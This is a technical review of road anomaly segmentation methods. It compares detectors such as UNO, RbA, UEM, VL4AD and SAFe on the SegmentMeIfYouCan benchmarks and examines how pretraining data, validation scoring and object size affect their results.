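Rai and colleagues attribute the reduction in false positives to information from several frames, but they report no single-frame version of CC-SAM2, so their experiments don't isolate that effect. Increasing the input from two frames to four lowered FPR95 on SOS from 3.5 to 2.7 but lowered pixel AP from 65.3 to 42.6. With eight frames, pixel AP was 16.9. A car at 50 km/h moves more than four metres between annotated frames, which are about a third of a second apart, so successive frames may differ too much for the memory to help.

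## Do these methods beat detectors built on smaller pretraining?

These methods mostly don't beat detectors built on smaller pretraining at finding large unknown objects. In 2024, UNO reached a pixel AP of 96.1 on RoadAnomaly21 without stand-in outliers, using a backbone pretrained on ImageNet. SAFe reached 95.9 in 2026 using two DINOv3 backbones and SAM 3. SAFe does better on small obstacles, scoring 95.5 on RoadObstacle21 without stand-in outliers, while UNO scores 89.0.

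Even the smaller pretraining datasets can be large. The usual weights for large Swin backbones come from ImageNet-22K, which has about 14 million labelled photographs, while VL4AD's encoder was trained on two billion captioned ones.

### Four detectors built on Mask2Former

In the 2025 survey by Shoeb and colleagues, RbA, UEM, Mask2Anomaly, UNO and EAM have the five highest pixel APs on RoadObstacle21. All except UEM build on Mask2Former.

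- **RbA** ("rejected by all") flags pixels with little total support for the known classes. Outlier training lowers that support on pasted objects.
- **Mask2Anomaly** scores whole masks. Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation*, argue that judging pixels one by one causes uncertainty at object borders and many false positives. Their training also pushes outlier masks away from those of known classes.
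- **EAM** trains all masks of known classes to avoid pasted objects. It then combines anomaly scores from the mask classifier and the pixel classifier over whole regions.
- **UNO** extends EAM with a separate class for outliers, which gives 21 classes in total. Its anomaly score combines the outlier class with "no object".

RbA, EAM and UNO use Swin-L, which has about 200 million weights. UEM's whole DINOv2 segmenter has about half as many, so a detector with narrower pretraining can have a larger network. Mask2Anomaly uses the much smaller ResNet-50.

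With outlier training, RbA's score on RoadObstacle21 is 95.1 in the survey but 91.8 in the paper by Zhong and colleagues. A misprint is unlikely, because FPR95 and component F1 differ too (0.08 and 57.4 in the survey, 0.5 and 60.9 in the other paper). RbA's results without outlier training match, so the outlier-trained results probably come from different versions of the model.

The two RbA entries probably differ in backbone. Shoeb and colleagues describe RbA with Swin-L, while Zheng and colleagues describe it with the smaller Swin-B and list component scores that nearly match the 91.8 entry. RbA scores 87.8 without outliers, so the gain from outliers is 4 points using the 91.8 entry and 7 using the other, but a larger backbone may account for part of the 7.

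### The families side by side

The table gives pixel AP and leaves out figures that appear to come from validation images. "ImageNet" means the backbone's usual weights.

| Method | Backbone | Pretraining data | Stand-in outliers | Names from test set | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mask2Anomaly (2023) | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | COCO | no | 88.7 | 93.2 |
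| RbA (2023) | Swin | ImageNet | none | no | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| RbA (2023) | probably Swin-B | ImageNet | COCO | no | 90.9 | 91.8 |
| RbA, other entry | probably Swin-L | ImageNet | COCO | no | not listed | 95.1 |
| EAM (2023) | Swin-L | ImageNet | yes | no | not listed | 92.9 |
| UNO (2024) | Swin-L | ImageNet | none | no | 96.1 | 89.0 |
| UNO (2024) | Swin-L | ImageNet | yes | no | 96.3 | 93.2 |
| PixOOD, all 19 classes (2025) | DINOv2 | unlabelled images | none | no | 86.0 | 82.6 |
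| UEM (2024) | DINOv2 | unlabelled images | COCO | no | 95.6 | 94.4 |
| Segment-level method (2024) | SAM | images with masks | real road obstacles | no | not listed | 92.0 |
| VL4AD (2024) | ConvNeXt-L | 2 billion captioned images | none | no | 82.5 | 76.4 |
| VL4AD, added names (2024) | ConvNeXt-L | 2 billion captioned images | none | from RoadAnomaly21 | 92.9 | 78.7 |
| Clipomaly (2025) | ViT-B | 400 million captioned images | none | no | 92.2 | not listed |
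| SOTA with RbA (2025) | Swin-B and SAM | ImageNet, images with masks | COCO | no | 93.9 | 91.9 |
| SAFe (2026) | two DINOv3 networks and SAM 3 | unlabelled images, images with masks | none | no | 95.9 | 95.5 |

Among methods trained with stand-in outliers, the two kinds of pretraining perform about equally well. UNO scores slightly higher than UEM on RoadAnomaly21 and slightly lower on RoadObstacle21, where the higher-scoring RbA entry beats both.

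When trained without outliers, UNO beats PixOOD on both tracks. The survey lists PixOOD's road-and-sidewalk score of 88.9 on RoadObstacle21 as the best result without outliers, but it omits the version of UNO trained without them, which scores 89.0. UNO's component F1 is also much higher, at 76.3 against PixOOD's 50.8.

Detectors with equal pixel AP can still differ in ordinary segmentation. Shoeb and colleagues found that outlier training lowered RbA's mIoU by 2.5 points, whereas UEM leaves the segmenter's weights unchanged.

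The ranking also depends heavily on the test images. Without outliers or added names, VL4AD beats UNO on the older RoadAnomaly, 88.9 to 82.4, but loses on RoadAnomaly21, 82.5 to 96.1, although the two datasets overlap. VL4AD scores low on the newer set largely because it confuses caravans with trucks. It still has the better component F1 there, 61.1 to 58.9.

On RoadObstacle21, VL4AD's component F1 is only 23.6. Zhong and colleagues suggest that CLIP represents small obstacles poorly because it was trained on pictures centred on one object. For this track they used the extra names from RoadAnomaly21, mostly animals and vehicles, so naming the test obstacles doesn't explain the rise from 76.4 to 78.7.

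Older detectors did much better on roads that look like those in Cityscapes. JSRNet, a 2021 method that flags areas it can't reconstruct as road, scored 74.2 on LostAndFound-NoKnown but 28.1 on RoadObstacle21. UEM beats it by 7 points on LostAndFound-NoKnown and by 66 on RoadObstacle21. DaCUP, JSRNet's successor, matches UEM on LostAndFound-NoKnown (81.4 against 81.0), though its FPR95 is worse, at 7.4 against 1.5. Much of the progress on RoadObstacle21 may therefore come from handling unfamiliar roads better.

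### Who did the scoring?

The test labels of SegmentMeIfYouCan are secret, so only the benchmark can score the test images. The newest published extract from its leaderboard appears to be the one that Reichard and colleagues printed in December 2025, for RoadAnomaly21 only. Its first six places are:

| Place | Method | Foundation model | Pixel AP | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | UNO | none | 96.1 | 2.3 |
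| 2 | SOTA with UEM | DINOv2 and SAM | 95.8 | 2.5 |
| 3 | FlowCLAS | DINO | 94.3 | 6.6 |
| 4 | SOTA with RbA | SAM | 93.9 | 7.9 |
| 5 | Maskomaly | none | 93.6 | 6.9 |
| 6 | Clipomaly | CLIP | 92.2 | 8.8 |

FlowCLAS fits a density model to DINO features. The extract lists every entry as trained without outlier data, but Zheng and colleagues trained the SOTA method on pasted COCO objects. Without the two SOTA entries, Clipomaly would rank fourth.

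Maskomaly's claim to need no anomalies also needs qualifying. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* explains that Maskomaly gives extra weight to four of Mask2Former's numbered masks, which tend to respond to anomalies. Someone presumably had to look at images with anomalies to find those four.

Authors can score their own methods on the validation images, but there are only 10 for RoadAnomaly21 and 30 for RoadObstacle21. The results can differ a lot from the test scores:

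| Method | RoadAnomaly21 AP: test / validation | RoadObstacle21 AP: test / validation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| maximum softmax | 28.0 / 40.4 | 15.7 / 43.4 |
| DenseHybrid | 78.0 / 61.1 | 87.1 / 89.5 |
| maximised entropy | 85.5 / 80.1 | 85.1 / 94.1 |
| RbA with outliers | 90.9 / 91.5 | 91.8 / 98.2 |
| SOTA with RbA | 93.9 / 96.4 | 91.9 / 98.3 |

The pixel scores of 96.4 and 98.3 that Zheng and colleagues report for SOTA almost certainly come from validation images. They don't label their scores as validation results, but their figures for several older methods match figures that the road-aware paper does label as validation results. Both kinds of score show a gain over RbA on RoadAnomaly21 and almost none on RoadObstacle21.

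The road-aware paper presents its own results as validation scores. Its method reached 92.8 on RoadAnomaly21, slightly below the 94.1 measured for Maskomaly in the same paper, and 93.2 on RoadObstacle21, where Maskomaly got 88.5.

VL-Anomaly's results are harder to interpret. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* states that only validation labels were available, but most of its figures for older methods match published test scores. The third column below gives the Mask2Anomaly scores reported by Zheng and colleagues and in the road-aware paper. These scores appear to be validation results.

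| Dataset | Mask2Anomaly, in the VL-Anomaly paper: AP / FPR95 | Mask2Anomaly, in other papers: AP / FPR95 | VL-Anomaly: AP / FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 88.7 / 14.6 | 94.5 / 3.3 | 95.1 / 3.5 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 93.3 / 0.2 | 88.6 / 0.3 | 91.0 / 0.6 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 46.0 / 4.4 | 69.4 / 9.5 | 69.5 / 8.4 |

If VL-Anomaly's own scores come from validation images, the third column is the fair comparison. In that comparison, VL-Anomaly's 23-point gain on Fishyscapes Lost and Found almost disappears, as does its sharp reduction in FPR95 on RoadAnomaly21. According to the paper, its version of Mask2Anomaly left out a refinement stage. That might explain weaker baseline scores, but not the stronger ones on RoadObstacle21.

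### Changing only the pretraining

The comparison across families can't isolate the effect of pretraining. UNO and VL4AD differ in architecture, decoder training and anomaly score as well as in their backbones' pretraining data. Resolution also varies. VL-Anomaly trains on crops of 380 by 760 pixels, while PixOOD enlarges its feature map sevenfold, and either choice could affect detection of an obstacle a few pixels wide.

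In the cleanest test, Zhong and colleagues changed only the pretraining of VL4AD's encoder. They trained each version three times, and two standard deviations of the frozen ImageNet version's results came to 5.7 points on RoadAnomaly and 13.7 on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. The 29-point gain on the small objects of Fishyscapes Lost and Found is well outside this variation between runs, but the 9-point gain on RoadAnomaly is less certain. The full VL4AD runs about 5% slower than a comparable model without text.

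Broad pretraining also did better in the backbone comparison by Nayal, Shoeb and Güney. But Swin with UEM scored 65.4 on RoadAnomaly, whereas UNO, which also uses a Swin backbone and outliers, scored 88.5. The two Swin networks may differ in size, but 23 points is a large gap. A decoder and anomaly score designed to work together can apparently make up for much of the disadvantage of narrower pretraining.

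Better features don't automatically improve a detector designed around Mask2Former either, since RbA got much worse on small obstacles with DINOv2. Training UNO once with a DINOv2 backbone and once with a Swin backbone of similar size, at the same resolution, would test more directly whether the leading detectors still gain from broad pretraining.

Zheng and colleagues tested SAM's contribution by adding it to RbA in three sizes:

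| Version | RoadAnomaly: pixel AP | Fishyscapes Lost and Found: pixel AP | Seconds per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RbA alone | 85.4 | 70.8 | 0.18 |
| with SAM-B, the smallest | 89.7 | 72.8 | 0.27 |
| with SAM-L | 91.2 | 73.6 | 0.32 |
| with SAM-H, the largest | 92.5 | 76.1 | 0.37 |

The smallest version of SAM brings more than half of the gain on RoadAnomaly. Adding SAM also raised Mask2Anomaly from 79.5 to 87.9 and RPL from 71.6 to 77.9 on that dataset. But all three sizes of SAM were trained on the same masks, so the differences between them show the effect of a larger network, not of broader data. Zheng and colleagues also did not test an encoder without SAM's pretraining, which would separate the effect of that pretraining from that of the extra outlier training.

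### Are the benchmarks saturated?

Shoeb and colleagues conclude that the available datasets have saturated. Pixel AP on RoadObstacle21 supports this conclusion, since the five best methods in their survey score between 92.9 and 95.1. Gaps of that size are hard to interpret when retraining can change a score by a few points.

Component F1 leaves much more room for improvement than pixel AP. On RoadObstacle21, RbA ranks first by pixel AP but fifth by component F1, with 57.4 against a best score of 78.4. On RoadAnomaly21, no method that Zhong and colleagues list has a component F1 above 65.4. Even pixel AP leaves room for improvement on LostAndFound-NoKnown, where the highest score on the survey's leaderboard is 85.1.

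The component scores are also somewhat generous because the benchmark uses the test labels to find the threshold with the best pixel-level F1, then counts objects at that threshold. Shoeb and colleagues warn that some methods work only within a narrow range of thresholds. Two detectors with the same published score could therefore perform very differently when an engineer must set the threshold in advance.

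Shoeb and colleagues also object that the street scenes are too simple, mainly because safety rules limit what researchers can record. They want new datasets that include moving and partly hidden unknown objects, as well as lidar and radar data alongside the camera images.

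## Were the test objects in the pretraining data, and which objects are still missed?

Many objects in the road benchmarks also appear in the tested models' training data. The benchmarks allow this, but a detector that finds a sheep after training on thousands of examples may still miss an object that no dataset contains.

Ilyas and colleagues call the training data of open-vocabulary detectors "large, diverse and hard to analyze". That description fits collections of billions of web images, but some other training sets have short class lists that anyone can compare with the benchmarks.

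### Objects that were certainly there

COCO labels 80 kinds of object, and ten of them are animals: bird, cat, dog, horse, sheep, cow, elephant, bear, zebra and giraffe. For RoadAnomaly21, Zhong and colleagues gave VL4AD the names of nine kinds of animal, and all nine are on COCO's list. (Only the bear is missing. The match is close enough to suggest that some names came from a standard list and not just from the test set's file names, so the photographs may not show all nine.)

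VL4AD's decoder was trained on labelled animals from COCO before it was trained on Cityscapes. RbA used some of the same animals as stand-in outliers during training, and Zhong and colleagues point out that three of RbA's outlier classes, cow, zebra and bear, also appear in RoadAnomaly.

COCO has no object class for tyres, traffic cones, caravans, trailers or tractors. YOLO-World, OmDet-Turbo and Grounding DINO were also trained on Objects365, which does have a class for traffic cones, as well as classes for tents, storage boxes and stuffed toys. When Grounding DINO draws a box around a stuffed toy in RoadObstacle21, it is detecting a kind of object that was labelled in its training data.

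DINOv2 trained without labels, so it has no class list. However, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, give the source of all 142 million training images:

| Source | Images | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-22K | 14.2 million | 10.0% |
| web images similar to ImageNet photographs | 97.8 million | 68.8% |
| Mapillary street-level photographs | 1.4 million | 1.0% |
| web images similar to Cityscapes | 1.0 million | 0.7% |
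| web images similar to KITTI, another driving dataset | 1.0 million | 0.7% |
| other sources | 26.7 million | 18.8% |

Almost 79% of DINOv2's training data is ImageNet or web images that resemble it. For each of the 1.28 million training photographs in the standard 1,000-class edition of ImageNet, Oquab and colleagues added the 32 most similar images from the web. That is an average of about 41,000 web images per class, although a similar image may not show the same object. The 1,000 classes include crate, tractor, teddy bear, rickshaw, car wheel and recreational vehicle, which is similar to a caravan. DINOv2's training images therefore included many of the types of object that count as unknown in the benchmarks.

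This also makes DINOv2 less different from the backbones of detectors like UNO, which are usually pretrained on ImageNet-22K. DINOv2 was trained on ten times as many images, but most of them are visually similar to those in ImageNet-22K.

### How Cityscapes helped select DINOv2's images

DINOv2 usually stays frozen in road anomaly detectors, which makes it look like a general model that has had no contact with driving data. In fact, Oquab and colleagues used the Cityscapes training images to choose part of its data:

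1. They collected about 1.3 billion images from web pages and removed duplicates. They also removed images too similar to those in the datasets they planned to use for evaluation, including Cityscapes. This left 744 million.
2. They grouped images by similarity into 100,000 clusters.
3. They matched the 2,975 Cityscapes training images to these clusters. Each cluster that matched more than three of them supplied 10,000 web images.
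4. This produced 1.39 million images, of which they kept one million.

The figure of 1.39 million implies that 139 of the 100,000 clusters looked enough like Cityscapes to be included. DINOv2 therefore trained on a million web images that somewhat resemble German city streets. It did not train on the Cityscapes photographs themselves, and the first step should have removed near-copies of them. Including the Mapillary and KITTI images, about 2.4% of its data came from street datasets or searches based on them.

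This selection probably didn't add many unknown objects, since images that resemble Cityscapes should mostly show roads, cars and buildings. It may have given DINOv2 better features for normal scenes, which also helps an anomaly detector. In the backbone comparison by Nayal, Shoeb and Güney, DINOv2 beat CLIP, and some of its lead could come from this selection. Retraining DINOv2 without the street images would show how much, but would take a lot of compute.

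### Exposure that is only likely

The captioned web collections are too large to inspect by hand. According to Zhong and colleagues, OpenAI gathered CLIP's 400 million images by searching for 500,000 text items taken from Wikipedia. These search terms presumably included "sheep", "tyre" and "caravan", but OpenAI has not released the data. VL4AD's encoder was trained on LAION-2B, an open collection of two billion captioned images, so researchers can search its captions for these words.

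The test photographs themselves may also have been in the pretraining data. Chan and colleagues assembled RoadAnomaly21 from openly licensed images that were already on the web, and LAION and DINOv2 got most of their images from the web too. DINOv2's filter against test images did not cover any road anomaly benchmarks. Chan and colleagues published a list of the images and their creators, so someone could look for each photograph in LAION.

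Such copies are much less likely for RoadObstacle21. Chan and colleagues took 222 of its 327 test photographs themselves and reused the other 105 from an earlier project. OpenAI released CLIP in January 2021, before the benchmark came out. Later web crawls could have found the photographs, but the benchmark distributes them in zip archives. Oquab and colleagues collected images displayed on web pages, so they would have found only the few examples shown there.

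This makes RoadObstacle21 a cleaner test than RoadAnomaly21. UEM, which uses DINOv2, has a pixel AP of 94.4 on RoadObstacle21 and 95.6 on RoadAnomaly21. If memorised test photographs explained much of UEM's success, it should score clearly lower on RoadObstacle21.

Even an exact copy of a test image in the pretraining data would help less than a copy of an exam would help a language model, since the exam text may include the answers. DINOv2 trains on images alone, and the test labels of both tracks are secret, so a copy could improve the features for that scene but wouldn't show which pixels count as unknown.

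### Exposure is not enough

Earlier detectors were also pretrained on some of the unknown objects. Segmentation models in 2019 usually started from ImageNet weights, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes include the tiger, yet the model in the Fishyscapes paper still labelled a tiger "person".

The question is therefore how much exposure a model needs and whether the method uses it. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on the amount for CLIP. It measures how zero-shot accuracy on a concept depends on how often the concept occurs in the pretraining data. Zero-shot accuracy is accuracy without further training on labelled examples for the task.

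Their procedure has five steps:

1. Collect 4,029 concepts, mostly nouns and class names, from 27 test datasets.
2. Search the captions of a pretraining dataset for each concept.
3. Run an image tagger called RAM++ over the pictures to find those that show the concept. (Clipomaly uses an earlier version of this tagger.)
4. Count the pairs in which the caption and the picture both match.
5. Compare the counts with the model's accuracy on each concept.

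Requiring both matches removes many errors. The word "caravan" in a caption may refer to a line of camels, and the caption of a campsite photo may not mention the caravans in it.

Udandarao and colleagues tested ten CLIP models trained on collections of 3 million to 400 million images. In every case, accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n),

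where n is the number of matching pairs, and a and b depend on the model and the task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model recognises 30% of the pictures of an object that occurs 1,000 times and 40% for an object that occurs 10,000 times. It would then need 100,000 examples to reach 50% and a million to reach 60%. Each further gain of ten points takes ten times as many pictures.

A frequent concept is also more likely to have training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures, which could produce the same pattern. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a collection of 200 million and repeated the analysis on a model trained on the rest. Accuracy dropped substantially, but frequency still predicted which concepts the model handled well. The pattern also held for models trained on 30 million artificial images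 with artificial captions.

More than two thirds of concepts occur at almost negligible rates in the pretraining datasets. The datasets also tend to lack the same concepts, with concept frequencies that correlate at 0.63 to 0.97 between datasets. Switching to another web collection would therefore probably not help much with objects that people seldom photograph.

To test rare concepts directly, Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 pictures of the 290 least frequent ones, including eggnog and the worm snake. The 40 CLIP models they tested were up to 20 points less accurate on these pictures than on ImageNet. Accuracy also dropped significantly for models trained on LAION-2B. The gap was smaller for larger models, so it may have shrunk further since 2024. Concurrent work by Parashar and colleagues on rare concepts in LAION-2B, which Udandarao and colleagues cite, supports these findings.

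### Does this apply to roads?

None of the 27 test datasets is a road anomaly benchmark, and the task also differs from anomaly detection. CLIP had to choose the right name from a list, so mistaking a rare bird for a more common one counts as an error. A road anomaly detector only has to establish that the bird belongs to none of the 19 known classes.

An object's rarity in the pretraining data should matter more when the object resembles a known class. A velomobile, a pedal-powered tricycle with a closed body, looks a little like a small car. If CLIP was trained on few captioned pictures of velomobiles, it may have no better match than "car", and adding "velomobile" to VL4AD's list of names may not help. Rarity should also matter for Clipomaly, which depends on finding the right name for an object.

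The result may not carry over to DINOv2, which learns without captions. Its data selection also partly compensates for rarity, because it added 32 web images for every ImageNet training photograph, however common the subject. This evens out the frequencies of ImageNet's classes but does not help with objects outside them.

Rare objects could also be a problem for detectors that train on generated outliers. Udandarao and colleagues found that image generators often draw rare concepts, such as the ocarina (a small wind instrument), incorrectly. These detectors would then train on inaccurate images of the rarest objects.

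### VL4AD's results by object type

Zhong and colleagues provide the most useful error breakdown for judging whether exposure to the test objects in pretraining matters. For each of five object types, they evaluated VL4AD on only the RoadAnomaly images that show that type, once with the known names alone and once with a name for that type added.

| Images that show | Pixel AP: no added name / with name | FPR95: no added name / with name |
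| --- | --- | --- |
| animals | 94.8 / 97.1 | 3.6 / 3.1 |
| boulders | 89.0 / 89.0 | 14.7 / 12.5 |
| cardboard | 82.7 / 89.0 | 10.8 / 3.0 |
| traffic cones | 62.6 / 69.1 | 9.1 / 5.6 |
| tyres | 7.4 / 18.0 | 67.2 / 3.8 |

Tyres have by far the worst scores, although the web is full of pictures of them. This suggests that errors don't depend mainly on how rare an object is on the web.

But the pixel AP column doesn't rank objects by difficulty alone, because pixel AP also falls when objects fill few pixels. If a detector finds 95% of the unknown pixels and wrongly flags 3.8% of the normal ones, about 86% of the pixels it flags are correct for an animal that fills 20% of the image, but only about 5% for a tyre that fills 0.2%.

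FPR95 counts only normal pixels and doesn't have this problem, so VL4AD's FPR95 of 67.2 on tyres shows a real failure. After Zhong and colleagues added the word "tire", it fell to 3.8, about the same as for animals. Pixel AP still reached only 18.0, probably because the tyres are small.

The failure probably occurs because Cityscapes labels include wheels as part of cars, trucks and buses, so a loose tyre looks like a piece of a known object. Hölle and colleagues give the same reason for the tyres that their DINOv2 method misses, so the error doesn't seem specific to CLIP-type encoders.

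Most tyres in web photographs are attached to vehicles, and a tyre lying alone on a road is much rarer. Tyres may therefore be less common than they seem, if what matters is how often an object appears by itself. But the frozen encoder could already distinguish the tyres from vehicles once a name for them was added, which suggests that this rarity is not the main reason they were missed.

Naming the boulders left pixel AP at 89.0 and lowered FPR95 only from 14.7 to 12.5, the highest FPR95 remaining after naming. VL4AD lists "rock" as a synonym for the known class "terrain", and "rock" probably fits a boulder about as well as "boulder" does. If so, the word list causes the error, and removing "rock" might reduce it but could cause more false alarms on rocky ground.

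RoadAnomaly has only 60 images, so the groups in this table must be small, though Zhong and colleagues don't state how many images are in each. Each image's score covers all its unknown objects, so a photograph in the cone group may also contain construction equipment. Differences of a few points mean little, but the drop from 67.2 to 3.8 is too large to dismiss, even if it comes from only a few photographs.

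Adding "tire" only raised pixel AP on all of RoadAnomaly from 88.9 to 89.8 and lowered FPR95 from 6.4 to 5.2. The change in FPR95 is smaller than the variation between training runs, so a reader of the main results would not notice that the model had barely detected tyres.

Good names also reduce false alarms in ordinary traffic. Zhong and colleagues set VL4AD's threshold so that it found 90% of the unknown pixels in RoadAnomaly, then ran it on Cityscapes images. It wrongly flagged about 2% of the pixels without added names and about 0.5% with names from RoadAnomaly. When they repeated the test with the same names but a threshold from Fishyscapes Lost and Found, it wrongly flagged 3% of the pixels with or without the names.

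### Why small obstacles are hard for VL4AD

On RoadObstacle21, VL4AD has a much lower pixel AP than UNO without stand-in outliers. Both have an FPR95 of 0.6, so VL4AD doesn't give very low scores to an unusual number of obstacle pixels. The larger difference is in the regions it reports. On average, only 19.0% of a region predicted by VL4AD lies on a real obstacle, against 74.9% for UNO. VL4AD also covers less of the real obstacles.

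Zhong and colleagues report in an appendix that VL4AD's scores for obstacles in validation images were often only slightly higher than those for the surrounding road, especially when the obstacle was far away. When they cropped the image to the area around an obstacle and ran the model on the crop alone, the obstacle stood out much more clearly, without many additional false alarms.

The object is the same in both versions, so a lack of crates in the pretraining data can't explain why VL4AD handles the cropped version better. The encoder can apparently represent the obstacle differently from the road, but much of that difference is lost when the obstacle is a tiny part of a large scene.

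The evidence is a few example images without scores. Cropping also changes more than the relative size of the obstacle, since it removes other objects that compete for the decoder's 250 masks. By contrast, RbA, which uses an ordinary backbone, already separated the obstacles well in the full image and produced more false alarms on the crops.

A car can't use this method directly, because Zhong and colleagues needed the true labels to know where to crop. It could instead divide every frame into 16 tiles and enlarge each one, but this would take up to 16 times as much computation. Zhong and colleagues suggest either training with more varied image sizes and positions or taking features from earlier layers of the encoder. Using earlier layers may be difficult, since Hölle and colleagues got poor results from those of DINOv2.

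### The case that common objects are no longer a problem

The strongest evidence for this view is SAFe's score of 89.7 on RoadAnomaly, which it reached using only frozen features, without needing training examples of objects such as sheep labelled as unknown. VL4AD's results on animals are even better, but its decoder was trained on labelled animals.

Animals were already fairly easy to detect before foundation models. Maximised entropy could do it in 2021 after training with COCO outliers. For animals, broad pretraining has mainly removed the need for outlier training, which is valuable but a smaller achievement than solving a previously unsolved task.

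Tyres and caravans also show that being common in pretraining data isn't enough for an object to be detected. The evidence supports the narrower claim that current methods find most large unknown objects that are common in that data and don't resemble a known class.

### The case that the problem has moved to objects rare on the web

The benchmarks are badly suited to showing whether models miss objects that people rarely photograph. RoadAnomaly21 consists of photographs that people uploaded and licensed for reuse, so such objects are unlikely to appear in it. For RoadObstacle21, Chan and colleagues chose from "available objects that can reasonably appear on a street", which also favours familiar things. They warn that their datasets are far too small to represent every type of anomaly.

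A detector could therefore score 95 on both tracks and still fail on a broken part from an unusual machine. Udandarao and colleagues' findings make this a serious possibility for CLIP-based methods.

The results on road objects give this view little direct support, though. The clearest failures that Zhong and colleagues found involve tyres and caravans, which are common objects. Methods that measure distance from known features might even detect a strange machine part more easily than a caravan.

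Existing data would allow a better test. RoadObstacle21 contains 31 types of object, and Chan and colleagues made sure that photographs of the same scene show the obstacle at noticeably different distances. Researchers could count how often each type occurs in LAION, then compare detection rates for objects of common and rare types that cover the same number of pixels. The organisers would have to take part, because they hold the test labels. Zhong and colleagues report scores by object type but no such counts, and their five types are too few to separate the effect of frequency from that of size.

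### The case for small objects, look-alikes and names

Obstacle size is the explanation that best fits the observed errors. It affects methods with very different training data, including Grounding DINO, which did far worse on small obstacles than on large ones. In the cropping experiment, the same obstacle could become easy to detect when it made up more of the image.

For look-alike objects, the best evidence is how much adding the missing words helped with tyres and caravans. The boulder results show that poorly chosen names for normal things can also cause errors.

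In these cases, the pretrained encoder seems to contain most of the necessary information, but the detector doesn't use it. This suggests that more pretraining data may help less than higher resolution or a better way of deciding what counts as normal. The evidence comes almost entirely from VL4AD, so it may apply less to detectors that don't compare images with words.

Small obstacles and look-alikes were already the hard cases before anyone applied foundation models to these benchmarks, so the errors may not have moved. In 2021, Chan and colleagues sorted the obstacles into eight groups by size and found that the methods of that time often failed to flag even one pixel of the smallest ones. Maximised entropy also had more trouble with unusual vehicles than with animals.
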